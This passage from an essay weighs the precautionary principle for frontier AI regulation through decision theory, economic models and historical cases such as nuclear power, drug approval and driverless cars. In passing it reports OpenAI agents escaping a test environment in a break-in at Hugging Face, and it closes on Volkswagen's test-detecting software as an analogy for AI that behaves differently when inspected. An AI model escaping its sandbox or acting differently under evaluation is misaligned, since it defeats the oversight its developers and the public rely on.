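In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a rule for when precaution should take priority. It starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is too cautious for general use. Suppose one option yields either 7 or 6, and another either 15 or 5. Someone following maximin would take the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

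Gardiner therefore limits the rule to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapted from the political philosopher John Rawls:

1. Nobody can reliably estimate how likely the outcomes are.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. Those outcomes are realistic.

Frontier AI fits the condition about probabilities fairly well. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on risk analysis for frontier AI, argues that besides lacking probabilities, nobody can even think of all the relevant events. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are sceptical of extinction forecasts, also say that the probabilities have no sound basis. Their criticism weakens the popular argument from a 10% chance of doom, but it helps satisfy Gardiner's rule. However, maximin requires a ranked list of possible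 outcomes, and if *Dark Speculation* is right, nobody can write a complete one.

The philosopher Greg Bognar would drop the special rule. When probabilities are unknown, he would treat the outcomes as equally likely and calculate as usual, which he says gives the same answers in Gardiner's cases. For AI, this would make the chance of catastrophe depend on how the outcomes are listed. If the only outcomes are catastrophe and no catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe is 50%. Splitting "no catastrophe" into a boom and a disappointment lowers it to a third, even though there is no new evidence.

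The hardest condition to meet is that people care little about the gains they might give up. In his September essay, Amodei predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. People who expect benefits like these don't meet the condition. Some defenders of precaution reply that certain outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. Even without that reply, the answer depends on the measure, since a 90-day wait only postpones the benefits that a permanent ban would give up.

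Human extinction is clearly unacceptable, but maximin gives no reason to prefer the cautious option unless that option also avoids unacceptable outcomes. Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump dismissed a slowdown in September 2026, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that President Xi called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". If neither government will stop, a pause by American companies alone cannot guarantee safety. An enforceable agreement between the two countries would come much closer to meeting maximin's condition.

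Whether the feared outcomes are realistic depends on which ones are meant. Amodei fears a takeover of computers across the internet, which could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Few people would call that unrealistic after the break-in at Hugging Face. But society could probably recover from it, so it doesn't support premise 3. The loss of all human control would support premise 3, but LeCun and Huang do not consider it realistic.

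The philosopher Jeroen Hopster observes that all scholars of the principle seem to agree on this condition, which he says requires a threat to be a realistic possibility and not a far-fetched fantasy. Another philosopher, David Resnik, would accept a threat as plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, which can draw on precedent and analogy, so comparisons have a legitimate use. But the headlights comparison only makes it plausible that a warning would come too late, without making it any more plausible that there is a precipice.

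Gardiner's rule thus supports modest restraint better than a full stop, because modest restraint sacrifices less and provokes fewer dangerous reactions. Daniel Steel, a philosopher of science, objects in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that the rule's conditions describe easy decisions, on which many other rules would agree with maximin. The conditions give little guidance when precaution requires large sacrifices or may not work, as would be true of a long pause in AI development. *There is no core to precaution* goes further, denying that any single decision rule can capture precaution, and instead offers several practices from navigation.

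### Risks on every side

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes the most famous objection to the principle in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), which argues that the strong version "leads in no direction at all". Every course of action, including regulation and doing nothing, creates some risk, so a principle that forbids risky actions forbids all of them. A regulator who blocked an AI model because it might help make a virus could also be blocking one that would help make the vaccine.

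Sunstein also explains why people still think the principle gives clear advice. They mind losses more than they value equal gains, and they focus on dangers that come easily to mind. They also tend to look at one problem at a time and miss the side effects of solving it. The mountain road example makes this last mistake easy because nobody in it is harmed when the car slows down. An ambulance driver would also slow down in fog, but would have to think much harder about how much, because a delay could harm the patient.

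Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that Sunstein criticizes a version that is easy to refute. They say that most versions apply only to severe dangers, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. This reply is fair for many chemicals but less convincing for AI, because some opponents of a slowdown believe that losing the lead to an authoritarian state would itself be a catastrophe.

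Steel offers a more exact answer. He breaks each use of the principle into a harm, a level of knowledge about it, and a precaution, and requires the precaution to be in proportion to the threat. Proportionality in turn has two parts:

- **Consistency.** The version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it.
- **Efficiency.** Among the precautions that pass this test, the less costly should be preferred.

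One version of the precautionary principle is "If there is scientific evidence that an activity could cause irrecoverable harm, stop it." This might support a pause in AI development by one country. But if there is similar evidence that the pause could cause irrecoverable harm by handing control of the technology to more reckless developers, the principle also forbids the pause. The proposal is then inconsistent, and its supporters need either a different precaution or better evidence about the developers. Compulsory testing by outsiders also has drawbacks, such as delay and the risk of leaks, but hardly anyone thinks these are irrecoverable, so requiring it is consistent with the principle.

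According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steel's procedure begins by choosing a safety target, so the efficiency test should compare the costs only of measures that could reach it. If governments always chose the cheapest consistent measure, they would never go beyond asking companies for a report.

Steel also rejects Sunstein's complaint that the weak version is trivial because nobody demands complete proof before acting. Governments have repeatedly delayed action against substances now known to be deadly, such as asbestos, because the proof was not yet complete. Steel reads the Rio text as a rule about how to make decisions. It excludes any method that can't reach a decision when probabilities are missing, which is often true of cost-benefit analysis.

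### When waiting pays

None of these principles shows how long a delay is worth accepting. A small example with invented numbers makes the question clearer.

A company has a model that has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If the company continues and the model is safe, society gains 100 units. If the model is dangerous, society loses 500. Abandoning the model is worth 0. The expected value of continuing now is

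0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40

The company could instead wait for a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. The delay costs 10 units. If the company abandons a flagged model and otherwise continues, there is an 81% chance that it continues with a safe model and a 2% chance that it continues with a dangerous one. The expected value of waiting is

0.81 × 100 − 0.02 × 500 − 10 = 61

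Waiting is better by 21 units. It would remain better unless the loss from delay exceeded 31 units or the test caught fewer than 38% of dangerous models.

Waiting has an advantage only if a warning would change the company's decision. If the company would continue whatever the test found, waiting is worth only 30, the value of continuing now minus the loss from the delay. The same is true if the test is too weak for a warning to justify stopping. A test that caught only 15% of dangerous models would flag so many safe ones by comparison that continuing with a flagged model would still be the better choice.

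The size of the possible loss also matters:

| Loss if the model is dangerous | Continue now | Wait, then continue unless flagged | Abandon | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 70 | 67 | 0 | Continue |
| 500 | 40 | 61 | 0 | Wait |
| 2,000 | −110 | 31 | 0 | Wait |
| 5,000 | −410 | −29 | 0 | Abandon |

If the loss is 5,000, even a model that passes the test is too dangerous to continue with, because the test misses one dangerous model in five. Only a better test would help, and if it caught 99% of dangerous models, waiting would be worth 66.

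The table also shows why a company and the public may disagree. Suppose the real loss is 500 but the company would bear only 200 of it. The company then does slightly better by continuing, although society would do much better if the company waited. This is an example of premise 4, and it gives a public authority a reason to step in even if no one is reckless.

Rivals make waiting less valuable. Suppose that whenever the test flags a dangerous model, there is a 50% chance that another company will build an equally dangerous one anyway. The expected loss rises by 0.08 × 0.5 × 500 = 20, which reduces the value of waiting to 41, almost the same as the value of continuing. Unlike a promise by one company, a rule that binds every company would restore the lost value.

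The example doesn't work for extinction, because nobody agrees on a finite number for that loss. If the number is infinite, any test that ever missed a dangerous model would be useless, and no model could go ahead. The 10% is also questionable, and not only because it lacks evidence. Amodei complains in his November essay that people treat AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, when developers can change the odds. If he is right, waiting is worth more than the example suggests, provided developers use the time to make the model safer.

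### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

The example assumes that a useful test will arrive if people wait. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by waiting from learning by doing, which means expanding a technology and seeing what happens. In the paper's model, nobody can scale the technology back once it has grown. Holding back now therefore preserves the option to stop later if bad news arrives.

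The two economists ask how a regulator should control a company that knows more than the regulator does and gains more from success, or suffers less from failure, than society. They prove that the best guarantee against the worst case comes from an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far the technology may grow in each period, which the regulator changes as information comes in. The company may go slower than the cap. Because it is keener on growth than society is, it would do so only with good reason, and then society benefits too.

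The model is a better argument for a speed limit than any comparison with roads, although it shows only what kind of rule to choose, not how strict to make it. Its regulator can measure how far the technology has grown, enforce the cap, and start from an agreed probability that the technology is good, while regulators of frontier AI can do none of these things.

Other economic models reach different conclusions about how fast to adopt AI because they assume different ways of learning. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that Acemoglu and Lensman favour gradual adoption when society learns about risks as time passes. Joshua Gans finds that faster adoption is generally better when people learn from adoption itself. AI involves both kinds of learning. Researchers can keep learning from existing models for years, but OpenAI discovered the holes in its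 test environment because its agents escaped through them.

In Gan's own model, slowing down may not be the most efficient precaution. The AI company in it divides its computing power between improving its AI systems, making them safer and serving customers, with shares of 50%, 5% and 45% at full speed. Some danger comes from each new step in capability, and some builds up every month that a powerful system is running. Slowing down gives safety research more time before each step, but it also adds months in which the second kind of danger builds up.

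In Gan's main scenario, customers give up services worth 11.5% of what they would have received during the period of fastest progress. The company puts the computing power this frees into safety research, much of it early on. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, depending on the risk assumed at full speed. Among the tested rules that also slowed model improvement, the best lowered the chance by less than one percentage point more.

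These figures follow from assumed risks, so they are not forecasts. The model also covers only one company and leaves out other uses governments might make of extra time, such as setting up an agency. Slowing the research becomes more attractive when customers have to give up more. Still, the result is a useful warning to supporters of the headlights argument that, even if the danger is grave and the state should act, the best rule may concern how companies use their computers rather than how fast they do research.

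### Resilience instead of restriction

The strongest general case against precaution for AI is Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. "Normal" here means comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades. They expect AI to spread slowly because people and organisations have to change how they work, and they think most of its risks come from use rather than development.

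They want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major goal in its own right, including by funding research into how criminals actually use AI and requiring companies to report on use and failures. For catastrophic risks they recommend resilience, meaning preparation that limits the damage when something goes wrong. Early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and better defences against hacking would help whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology.

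Narayanan and Kapoor oppose licensing and other attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few developers. They argue that malicious developers would ignore licensing rules, and that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread. They also argue that relying on only a few models would make society fragile because one flaw could affect everyone, as when worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They conclude that if AI is a normal technology, drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make society less safe.

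They also object on principle that a liberal state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Supporters of precaution can answer that liberalism also allows the state to limit one person's freedom to prevent harm to others. This principle traditionally covers probable harm, but some philosophers extend it to harm that is merely plausible if it would be severe enough. The disagreement is therefore about how much evidence a state needs before it may use force, and the lack of consent from the people at risk is a good reason to require less.

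Narayanan and Kapoor wrote before the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in began in an internal test, which weakens their view that most risks come from use. But it also supports their emphasis on resilience, since better defences at Hugging Face would have stopped the agents however badly OpenAI supervised them. Their argument against licensing is stronger against licences that limit the number of developers than against a rule that lets anyone who passes the tests proceed.

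They prefer policies that remain harmless if the assumptions behind them prove false, but they admit that some of their own proposals, such as encouraging the release of open models, might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing those proposals cautiously and being ready to change course.

### Preparing powers without using them

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock propose that governments prepare to regulate AI but not regulate it yet. They assume that AI could transform society within about ten years, that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, and that nobody yet knows the best way to govern it. Capable institutions take years to build, so a government that waits until the danger is clear will act too late. They criticize the precautionary principle for offering little help in choosing what to regulate, because it starts from uncertainty about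 the risks.

Their programme includes reporting requirements, protection for whistleblowers, secure channels between allied governments, legal definitions that officials can update quickly, and the ability to test models before release. They expect the burden on companies to be negligible and taxpayers to bear most of the cost.

In the worked example, these measures would make it possible to act on a warning, though they would not show whether the model was dangerous. The test is worthless if no one can act on its warning. A government without such preparation may have to improvise, as the United States did when it used export controls against two of Anthropic's models.

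Radical optionality has its own weakness, because somebody still has to decide when to use the powers. An agency with excellent staff could still act too late if it waits for unmistakable evidence. Legislators could reduce this danger by agreeing on triggers in advance, but companies would then fight over the triggers as they now fight over the rules.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, also think the main task for now is to reduce uncertainty. They suggest that rules should apply to companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research, rather than to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at programming and mathematics, and a threshold based on computing power would almost certainly not have covered it. Rules for companies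 could also cover risks that have nothing to do with a particular model, such as sabotage by an employee. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the rules should be.

### Acting before release or before development

Supporters of earlier intervention doubt that governments will be able to wait. Testing before release catches some dangers while a company can still withhold the model. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* argues that such testing is necessary but comes too late for other dangers. A company that discovers a dangerous ability just before release already has the model on its computers, where someone could steal it. Other people can also change a model after it has passed its tests. Researchers have removed a model's safety training for as little as $200.

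The article therefore proposes that governments define some systems as too risky to build, and require guarantees of safety before development begins. This fits the headlights argument better than a test before release does, because development already corresponds to driving. But developers can't say in advance what the next model will be able to do, so a strict requirement for guarantees would amount to a ban on building it. The case is better for permits that cover only tests with the safeguards off, because an authority can inspect the test environment beforehand.

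### What each measure needs

Some measures need more of the argument than others, though people often treat its five premises as a package that either justifies regulation or doesn't. The table ranks four measures by how much of the argument they need, from least to most.

| Measure | What must be true about visibility | How bad the harm must be | What companies must be failing to do | What else must be true |
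|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Outsiders cannot see what developers know | Serious | Publish enough | Publication does not give away dangerous secrets |
| Compulsory outside testing | Developers cannot show that they would detect serious hazards | Serious, and borne by others | Test thoroughly and report honestly | Testers get enough time and access |
| Licensing | The same, and tests can still tell safer models from more dangerous ones | Too great to leave to lawsuits and later correction | Hold back models that they cannot show to be safe | The regulator is competent, and the delay costs less than it saves |
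| Pause | Warnings could come too late at any pace that companies would accept | Irrecoverable | Slow down enough, even under a licence | Rivals stop too, and people use the time well |

The case for disclosure requires only a weak form of premise 5, close to the Rio version. It doesn't require premise 1, because disclosure doesn't make anyone slow down. Narayanan and Kapoor support disclosure although they reject most of the argument. The case for compulsory testing assumes somewhat more, but it doesn't depend on forecasts of extinction. Huang rejects those forecasts but supports outside auditors.

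Licensing is the first measure that needs Wingspread's burden of proof, because it keeps a model off the market until the developer has made its case. The evidence supports the claim that developers can't show they would see the hazards in time, and licensing is a natural response. The main doubts are about the harm and the regulator. A danger well short of extinction, such as an attack that killed thousands of people, could justify requiring a licence, since aircraft need certificates because of smaller dangers.

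Amodei's speed limit on AI that builds AI falls between a licence and a pause. It doesn't require companies to stop, but the argument for it assumes that slowing down helps, which isn't one of the five premises. Karpf's objection to letting the industry regulate itself applies to all these measures.

The case for an indefinite global pause depends on the strongest version of every premise. It also requires cooperation that the US and Chinese governments have so far refused, and a reason to think that no less burdensome measure would be enough. The case for a legal power to order a pause requires much less. A legislator who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely could still vote to create that power, with published conditions for using it, because it would impose little burden if the conditions never arose.

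## Safety rules that did harm

A licence or a pause is worthwhile only if the delay does less harm than it prevents. Opponents of AI regulation cite industries in which, they say, delay did far more harm than good. Most of their examples come from the industries that supporters of precaution also cite.

### The man with the red flag

In 1865 the British Parliament cut the speed limit for "locomotives" on public roads from 10 mph to 4 mph in the country and from 5 mph to 2 mph in towns. Each locomotive needed a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk 60 yards ahead with a red flag, warn riders and help horses past.

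These locomotives were steam engines weighing up to 14 tons, which hauled wagons and farm machinery and frightened horses. The rule was harsh but not absurd for such machines, and it did more damage once it covered lighter ones. According to the Encyclopedia Britannica's *Motor Vehicles* (1911), an appeal court in 1881 applied the restrictions to every self-propelled vehicle, including a steam tricycle.

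Parliament had dropped the flag in 1878, but it kept the speed limits and the walker, who now had to be 20 yards ahead of the vehicle. Motor Sport's *Red Flag* (2014) describes how a village constable saw William Arnold drive an imported Benz through Kent at about 8 mph in January 1896, set off after him and caught up half an hour later. Arnold paid more than £4 in fines and costs, a large sum at the time. That November a new Act freed vehicles under three tons from the old rules and let them travel at up to 14 mph.

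Karl Benz patented his car in 1886, so the law could have delayed petrol cars in Britain by ten years at most. *The growth of motor traffic*, from the 1963 government report *Traffic in Towns*, says the law kept cars from becoming established "for a few years" after the first one arrived in 1888. By 1914 Britain had nearly 400,000 motor vehicles. Some historians of the industry think the law hardly mattered. They attribute the slow start to cheap coal, good steam engines and manufacturers who cared more about fine engineering than about production. Starting late also helped British firms avoid mistakes that French firms had already made.

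The red flag law may have done more harm to light steam carriages, which had become rare in Britain by the 1880s. But France had no such law, and steam carriages didn't catch on there either. Nobody has shown that the law caused deaths, and it may have prevented some by delaying cars.

The Locomotive Act is therefore weak evidence that precaution causes deaths, but good evidence that rules go out of date. Parliament regulated a category of machine, whereas a rule that drivers must be able to stop within the distance they can see would have needed no amendment, because a light car stops sooner than a 14-ton engine. AI laws that apply above a fixed amount of computing power could become as outdated as the Act did.

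### Nuclear power

American reactors cost roughly $1,000 per kilowatt in the 1960s. Some of those finished after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island cost nearly $11,000, after adjusting for inflation and leaving out interest. Pielke (2026), in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, blames much of the increase on regulators who changed the rules during construction. The number of official guides to acceptable design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, and builders sometimes had to tear out finished work. Reactors under construction at the time of the accident cost 2.8 times as much as earlier ones and took 2.2 times as long to build.

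The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* also finds an earlier jump. In 1971 a court ruled that reactor licensing had to comply fully with a new environmental law, and licensing stopped for two years while officials rewrote their rules. Reactors completed under the new rules cost about 25% more and took over two years longer. The timing of both jumps suggests that regulation raised costs, but wages and material prices also rose quickly in the 1970s. The institute accepts that the lack of standard designs played a part too.

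*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) attributes 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. Pielke links this increase partly to changing regulations. But the paper also cites interview evidence that workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because of missing tools and materials, crowded work areas and clashing schedules.

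They could be more exact about the containment building, the airtight shell around the reactor. They attributed about 30% of the increase in its cost between 1976 and 2017 to inspectors and other safety staff interrupting the work. That figure can't be applied to a whole plant, because the direct cost of the containment was only 3 to 4% of the total. It may also understate the effect of regulation on the containment itself, because a redesign that made the steel shell five times thicker added a great deal to the cost, and one purpose of the redesign was to cool the reactor in an emergency with less help from its operators.

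The Cato Institute is a think tank that usually opposes regulation, but its *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy* says that it is difficult to separate the effect of the rules from that of bad management, and that nobody knows whether the rules were worth their cost.

South Korea also licenses its reactors, yet by Pielke's figures its newest ones cost about 40% less per kilowatt than its first. One state-owned company built the same design repeatedly. Costs can therefore fall under strict rules if the rules stay the same during construction. AI regulators would find this hard to copy, because the models they test change every few months.

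Countries that build fewer reactors burn more coal and gas, which pollute the air. Kharecha and Hansen calculated in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths by replacing fossil fuels. Benjamin Sovacool and other critics accused them of choosing the worst estimates for coal, which Kharecha and Hansen denied in a published reply.

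After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Germany decided to close all its reactors. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. In an earlier version of their research, they estimated 1,100 extra deaths a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. At that rate, the closures would kill more people in four years than the roughly 4,000 whom United Nations agencies expected to die among those most exposed to radiation from Chernobyl. Other estimates of deaths from Chernobyl, which include people exposed to much less radiation, are in the tens of thousands.

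Some researchers give far higher figures for the cost of turning away from nuclear power:

- Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, estimate that the slowdown after Chernobyl cost 318 million years of life worldwide, 141 million of them in the United States. They warn that the worldwide figure "should not be interpreted literally", and they could not put a value on the meltdowns avoided.
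- Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, estimate that the United States could have avoided 2.3 million early deaths if Three Mile Island had not turned the country against nuclear power. In their alternative history, it has about 200 more reactors, reactors are about three times as powerful, and nuclear power supplies 94% of the country's electricity.

The German figure is the most believable of these because it is based on reactors that existed and what replaced them. The larger figures depend on assumptions about how many reactors countries would otherwise have built, and American costs were already rising before either accident. Germany made a political decision to shut working plants, so the closures are better evidence against bans than against licensing.

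Makarin and colleagues also found that countries that stopped building reactors out of fear kept their old ones running past the planned retirement date. Plants kept running that long are more likely to have accidents, so the people living near them were in more danger.

### Medicines

In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and to get the Food and Drug Administration's approval before selling it. Under the older law, a company could start selling a drug if the agency did not object in time.

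The number of new drugs then fell from about 40 a year to about 16. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman used earlier trends to estimate how many would have appeared without the law, and concluded that the loss to patients was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10% on medicines. William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared the United States with Britain between 1962 and 1971 and found that nearly four times as many new drugs were available only in Britain as only in the United States. This gap became known as the drug lag.

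Other economists pointed out that the decline had begun before 1962 and that Britain had one too. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas found that during the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the American figure would have fallen as much as the British one without the American law, the law roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug.

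Critics of the agency often cited beta blockers, a class of heart drugs that reached British patients years before American ones. They estimated that one beta blocker, practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year. But British doctors then found that practolol damaged some patients' eyes and scarred the lining of the abdomen, in some cases fatally, and its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975. Safer beta blockers did save many lives, so some patients still died because of the delay. The law also led the agency to re-examine about 3,400 products approved before 1962, and the agency found more than 1,000 of them ineffective.

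A 1992 law allows a cleaner comparison between slow and fast drug approval. Companies began to pay fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and approvals became much faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the earlier access had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs approved in this period and later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most 56,000 years. The old delays had therefore probably done more harm than good.

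But companies still had to run the same trials. Much of the harm came from applications waiting for someone to read them, which more staff could fix without lowering the standard. Outside testers of AI complain of having too little time, and an agency with few testers would have to choose between long delays and poor tests.

### Driverless cars

In 2017 Congress considered two bills, the SELF DRIVE Act and the AV START Act, that would have created national rules for driverless cars and overridden some state laws. Neither became law. In the R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer argue that the bills' failure led to many deaths. They note that more than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024, and that only 10 cities have authorised driverless cars. They blame safety advocates who warned that the public would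 become "crash test dummies", and they expect state AI laws to do similar harm.

Frazier and Thierer don't estimate how many of those people the bills would have saved. If driverless cars had done 1% of all American driving in those years and caused 80% fewer deaths per mile, they would have prevented about 2,200 deaths. That many deaths is a serious loss, but it is less than 1% of the total.

Even that assumes the law was the main obstacle, but Waymo, the leading American operator, expanded slowly more because the engineering was difficult than because of Congress. The bills would have let manufacturers sell many more cars without steering wheels, but Waymo's cars had them. Arizona and several other states already welcomed driverless cars, and Waymo opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

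Driverless cars now look much safer than human drivers. Waymo reports that by September 2025 its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human at the wheel, and had about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had in the same areas. These are the company's own figures, for the cities and conditions it chose. They show little about deaths, because human drivers would have had only one or two fatal crashes over that distance.

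Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, takes the opposite view in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum, 2023). Cummings wrote that automotive AI had been linked to at least 25 deaths in the United States, that driverless cars were hit from behind or hit others about twice as often as cars with human drivers, and that their failures were hard to predict. The death count includes systems that only assist a driver, so it is not a fair measure of Waymo's cars. Cummings wants permits and limits on where the cars may operate, but considers it irresponsible to call for a ban or even a pause.

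A crash soon gave the case for permits some support. In October 2023 a driverless car made by Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another vehicle had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and the company later admitted filing a false report about the crash. Because the state could act against Cruise alone, it did not have to stop all driverless cars, and Waymo's kept running.

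There is still a good argument for allowing a technology early. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, compared allowing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them early saved more lives in nearly every scenario, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands more over several decades. The argument depends on knowing that the cars are already a little safer than the drivers they replace. A frontier model that can do things no earlier product could may have nothing comparable to measure it against.

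### Who gains from the rules

Some critics suspect that companies ask for safety rules to keep competitors out. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry controls the rules or the agency meant to restrain it. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* reports that LeCun made this charge in 2023. He blamed calls for regulation on the "superiority complex" of leading companies that claimed only they could be trusted to develop AI safely. LeCun worked for Meta, which was giving its models away and had its own reasons to oppose limits on doing so.

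Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, develops a more worrying version in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was answering the policy paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, many of whose writers had links to OpenAI and Google. Howard argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, just as nobody can guarantee that a computer or a pen is. A safety rule would therefore end up allowing the public only a restricted service, while people inside a few companies kept the full model. If AI became extremely powerful, those people would have a dangerous advantage over everyone else, including governments, and others would try to steal the model or take over the companies. He adds that the licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world.

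Howard would regulate uses instead, especially risky ones such as medicine, and require disclosure when anyone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure. He argues that developing a model cannot itself do harm, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. The test that led to the Hugging Face break-in could count as a use, but then rules on use would have to apply inside the laboratories, and Howard wanted to keep regulators out of them. A licensing law would still need to address his worry about power.

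The suspicion has some historical support. After Chernobyl, American fossil fuel companies gave more money to politicians, and Makarin and colleagues found that these donations became associated with votes against nuclear power. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions became more likely to speak against nuclear power. *Traffic in Towns* says that Parliament passed the Locomotive Acts to protect the railways from steam coaches, though historians dispute this. In these cases, however, the beneficiaries were rivals of the regulated industry, whereas LeCun and Howard accuse AI companies of seeking rules for their own industry.

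The companies' behaviour doesn't clearly support that charge. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans for the largest models. But a company may oppose a strict law and still welcome a weak one that burdens its smaller rivals more.

People who gain from a warning can still be right. The fossil fuel lobby gained from fear of Chernobyl, but the reactor there did have critical design flaws, and engineers had to modify every other reactor of its type. Amodei's warnings about frontier models may also be right, even if he stands to gain from them. Suspicion about motives is more useful for designing rules than for judging whether a warning is true. Legislators can exempt small developers, publish the standards, and grant a licence to anyone who meets them.

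### Delay and the size of the accident

The foggy road analogy leaves out people harmed by delay, such as the heart patients who waited for beta blockers. Regulators can easily overlook them too. When a drug injures people, the victims are named and Congress holds hearings, but the patients who die waiting for a drug, whom Frazier and Thierer call an "invisible graveyard", seldom know that it exists.

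Researchers can roughly estimate these losses and compare them with the accidents the rules were supposed to prevent. The comparison makes sense because those accidents had limits. A traction engine could kill a few people on a road. Thalidomide and Chernobyl were much larger disasters, but most people were never in danger from them, and the survivors could change the rules.

The same calculation gives a very different result when the possible harm has no limit. Suppose that AI will one day save a million lives a year through new medicines, and that a rule delays this by 90 days. About 250,000 people would die because of the delay. Preventing another accident like Chernobyl would not justify that, even using the higher estimates of Chernobyl's death toll. But if the feared accident would kill all 8 billion people alive, and the rule lowered the chance of that accident by at least one in 32,000,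 the rule would save more lives on average than the delay lost.

Nobody can measure so small a change in risk, so supporters of almost any rule could say that it passes this test. Opponents have a similar difficulty, because the harm done by past delays is a decisive argument against an AI rule only if AI's worst accidents are limited too. LeCun and Huang think they are, while Hubinger and Christiano do not.

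## Where AI is unlike a car, an aircraft or a reactor

People dispute whether an AI accident could kill everyone, but not whether a car can go over a precipice or a reactor core can melt. This is one of several differences between AI and older machines, and each may weaken the case for precaution, strengthen it, or only change which rule would fit.

### Disputed hazards

Bengio's driver can't tell whether there is a bend ahead, but knows that driving off a precipice would wreck the car. Reactor engineers likewise knew that fuel would melt without cooling, long before this happened at Three Mile Island.

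Some builders of the atomic bomb feared that the first explosion might ignite the atmosphere. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes the physicist Arthur Compton as saying it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run that risk. But physicists understood the reactions well enough to calculate that the air would not burn, and they went ahead with the test in July 1945. Nobody can make a similar calculation about whether AI will escape human control.

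This difference weakens the case for the most burdensome measures, such as a long pause, because that case depends on premise 3, that the harm could be irrecoverable. It barely weakens the case for rules about hacking, which is already a real danger.

### No fixed use

An airliner carries people and cargo between airports, and its certificate lists the weights, speeds and conditions allowed for those flights, but a general-purpose AI model has no such list. People use Claude to write software, for example, while a column in Hindustan Times describes some of the misuse that Anthropic reported in September 2026. One user wanted help making chikungunya, a viral disease, more harmful, and a group tied to Iran used the model to choose which US warships to strike.

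A regulator therefore can't certify that a model is fit for its purpose, though it can test for particular dangers, as it would under Amodei's plan. Medicines are a partial precedent. Regulators approve a drug for a particular illness, but doctors may prescribe it for others, and reports of side effects cover those uses too.

A regulator's mistakes also do more harm when a technology has many uses. If a regulator blocks a new airliner, airlines can keep flying their old ones, but blocking a general-purpose model could hold up medical research, teaching and programming at once.

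### A machine that responds to its inspector

A car's brakes normally work the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, but the emissions controls in Volkswagen's diesel cars did not. In 2015 the company admitted that about 11 million of its cars contained software that could recognise an emissions test and cut pollution during it. Researchers had exposed the problem by measuring exhaust on the road, and the European Union later added road tests to its approval procedure.

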